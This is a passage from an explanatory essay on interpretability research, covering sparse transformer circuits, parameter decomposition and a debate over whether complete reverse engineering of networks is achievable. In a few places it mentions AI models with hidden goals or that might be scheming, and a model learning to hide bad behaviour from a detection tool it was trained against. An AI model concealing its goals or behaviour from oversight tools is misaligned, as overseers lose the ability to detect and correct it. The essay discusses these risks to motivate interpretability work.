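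They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they froze as many nodes as possible at their average activity to search for the smallest circuit that could do it. A node is a single neuron, or a single channel through which one part of the network reads from or writes to another, and an edge is a weight that isn't zero. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

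One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to where the quotation must close. The model still does the task almost perfectly when everything outside the circuit is frozen, and does badly when only the circuit is removed.

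In another task, the model has to close a simple list with one square bracket and a list inside a list with two. The circuit that Gao and colleagues describe has 7 nodes and 4 edges. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over the text so far, and outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

Anyone who knows that the model counts brackets by averaging can work out how to make it fail. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In a text of ten symbols, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model closes both simple and nested lists correctly. In a nested list of twenty symbols, the two opening brackets average only 0.1, so we would expect the model to close it wrongly, with a single bracket. An extra opening bracket in a comment before a simple list should cause the opposite mistake. Gao and colleagues tested both changes on the model, and each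 caused the expected mistake. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary networks of similar ability.

This is the best evidence in the study, because a short description gave correct answers to questions that weren't among the 20 tasks. But the researchers' account of the bracket circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. The channels they did describe have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and nobody has explained what most of them are for. Gao and colleagues also chose the three circuits they examined closely because these seemed simple, and each still took about a day of a researcher's time. Someone applying the question standard would add that an auditor couldn't use any of this to find out whether the model had a hidden goal.

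Sparse models with readable circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the team doesn't expect them ever to match the most capable models. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both simplicity and capability, but the team has not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. It concedes that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", much as Lillicrap and Kording suspected.

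The team also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with translators between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single mark. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect, and the team calls these results preliminary.

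*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

### Splitting a network into components

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained network and applies the description standard almost literally. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest total description of its behaviour across the training inputs. Together, the components must reproduce the network's weights. Each should be simple, and the network should need as few as possible for any one input.

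The newest version splits each matrix of weights *W* into a sum of very simple matrices. When the matrix acts on some activations **x**, the result is approximately

*W***x** ≈ (**v**₁ · **x**) **u**₁ + (**v**₂ · **x**) **u**₂ + …

Each term measures how much of one pattern, **v**, is in the activations and adds another pattern, **u**, to the output in proportion. If **x** contains none of **v**₁, then **v**₁ · **x** is zero and the first term adds nothing, so a description of the computation for that input can leave it out.

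A component that seems unnecessary may still matter. If two components have large effects that cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one spoils the output. The method therefore requires that researchers can remove the unneeded components in any combination, wholly or partly, without spoiling the output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tries combinations at random. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues instead search for the combination that does the most damage, which is a much harder test to pass by luck.

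Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a language model with 67 million weights and four layers. Many of the components had roles that people could recognise. One pair, for example, detects the word "it" followed by a form of the verb "to be". Some of these computations were spread over several attention heads and would have been hard to find by studying the heads one by one. The researchers also rewrote part of the model by hand to change how it predicts emotions, and its predictions changed as intended.

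The edit let researchers answer a question about an intervention, which few other methods of describing a network have done. But the descriptions are short only for one input at a time. Other inputs need other components, and a full list would be far too long to keep in mind. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the short descriptions to combine into an account of the whole algorithm, but say more work remains. Until then, people with the components can say which ones the model used on the inputs they studied, but can't quickly tell whether another input would lead to a given output.

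In a footnote, they remark that one would first have to accept that networks larger than toy examples have such mechanisms. A search for the best set of components will always return some set, even for a network that has only what Marr called a Type 2 theory. The hand edit is some evidence that these components are real, but it covers only a small part of the model.

### Is full understanding still a sensible goal?

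Leo Gao, the first author of the study of sparse models, defends complete reverse engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares it to using a debugger, a tool that lets programmers watch a program's internal state as it runs. Programmers who instead print out a few values at a time can easily form a misleading picture, and a debugger may immediately reveal assumptions they didn't know they were making. He thinks the same applies to a model that might be scheming, since its outward behaviour could fit several explanations. He also argues that people who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working.

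One commenter asked what full understanding would enable anyone to do. The commenter considers it unattainable if it means being able to answer arbitrary questions about the model, because models absorb more of the world's detail than any human could hold. Plenty of time for each question doesn't help enough, since the person would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. If good approximate answers will do, the commenter sees little difference between full understanding and the pragmatic approach.

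The point about detail is the same as Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons, and both concern a model's facts more than its procedures. The point about hidden structure is harder to answer. It applies to the circuits in sparse models, where most connections are unexplained, and to the largest network in *AlgZoo* that researchers tried to explain.

Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that pragmatic tools can only be so useful. If developers use a tool to detect bad behaviour and then train the model until the tool no longer detects any, they may teach the model to hide the behaviour from the tool. People who understood the model fully could correct the cause instead. The commenter admits that reaching that understanding might take ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of work by AI systems.

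Google DeepMind treats reverse engineering as one bet among several and doesn't say it should stop. It sees no sign that readable models will become efficient enough to compete with the most capable ones. It also notes that networks often repair themselves: when researchers disable one part, others compensate, which makes the experiment misleading about what the part did. Gao accepts that sparse models can't replace the most capable ones, but he hopes that people who fully understood a small language model would recognise the same patterns in larger ones.

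The two sides also disagree about how to score an explanation. Gao suggests replacing a network's activations with the ones the explanation predicts, then checking whether the network still performs as well. He reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He finds this encouraging because it leaves plenty of room to measure progress. Google DeepMind wants to judge reverse engineering, like everything else, by its results on practical tasks.

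The test that Gao and colleagues use checks whether an explanation is accurate but not whether it is short, since a copy of the network would pass. A practical task may not require an explanation at all. The trick with long lists comes closer to meeting both standards, because Google DeepMind counts handmade inputs that test a claim about a model as a good task, and Gao and colleagues found their inputs by reading a circuit with four edges.
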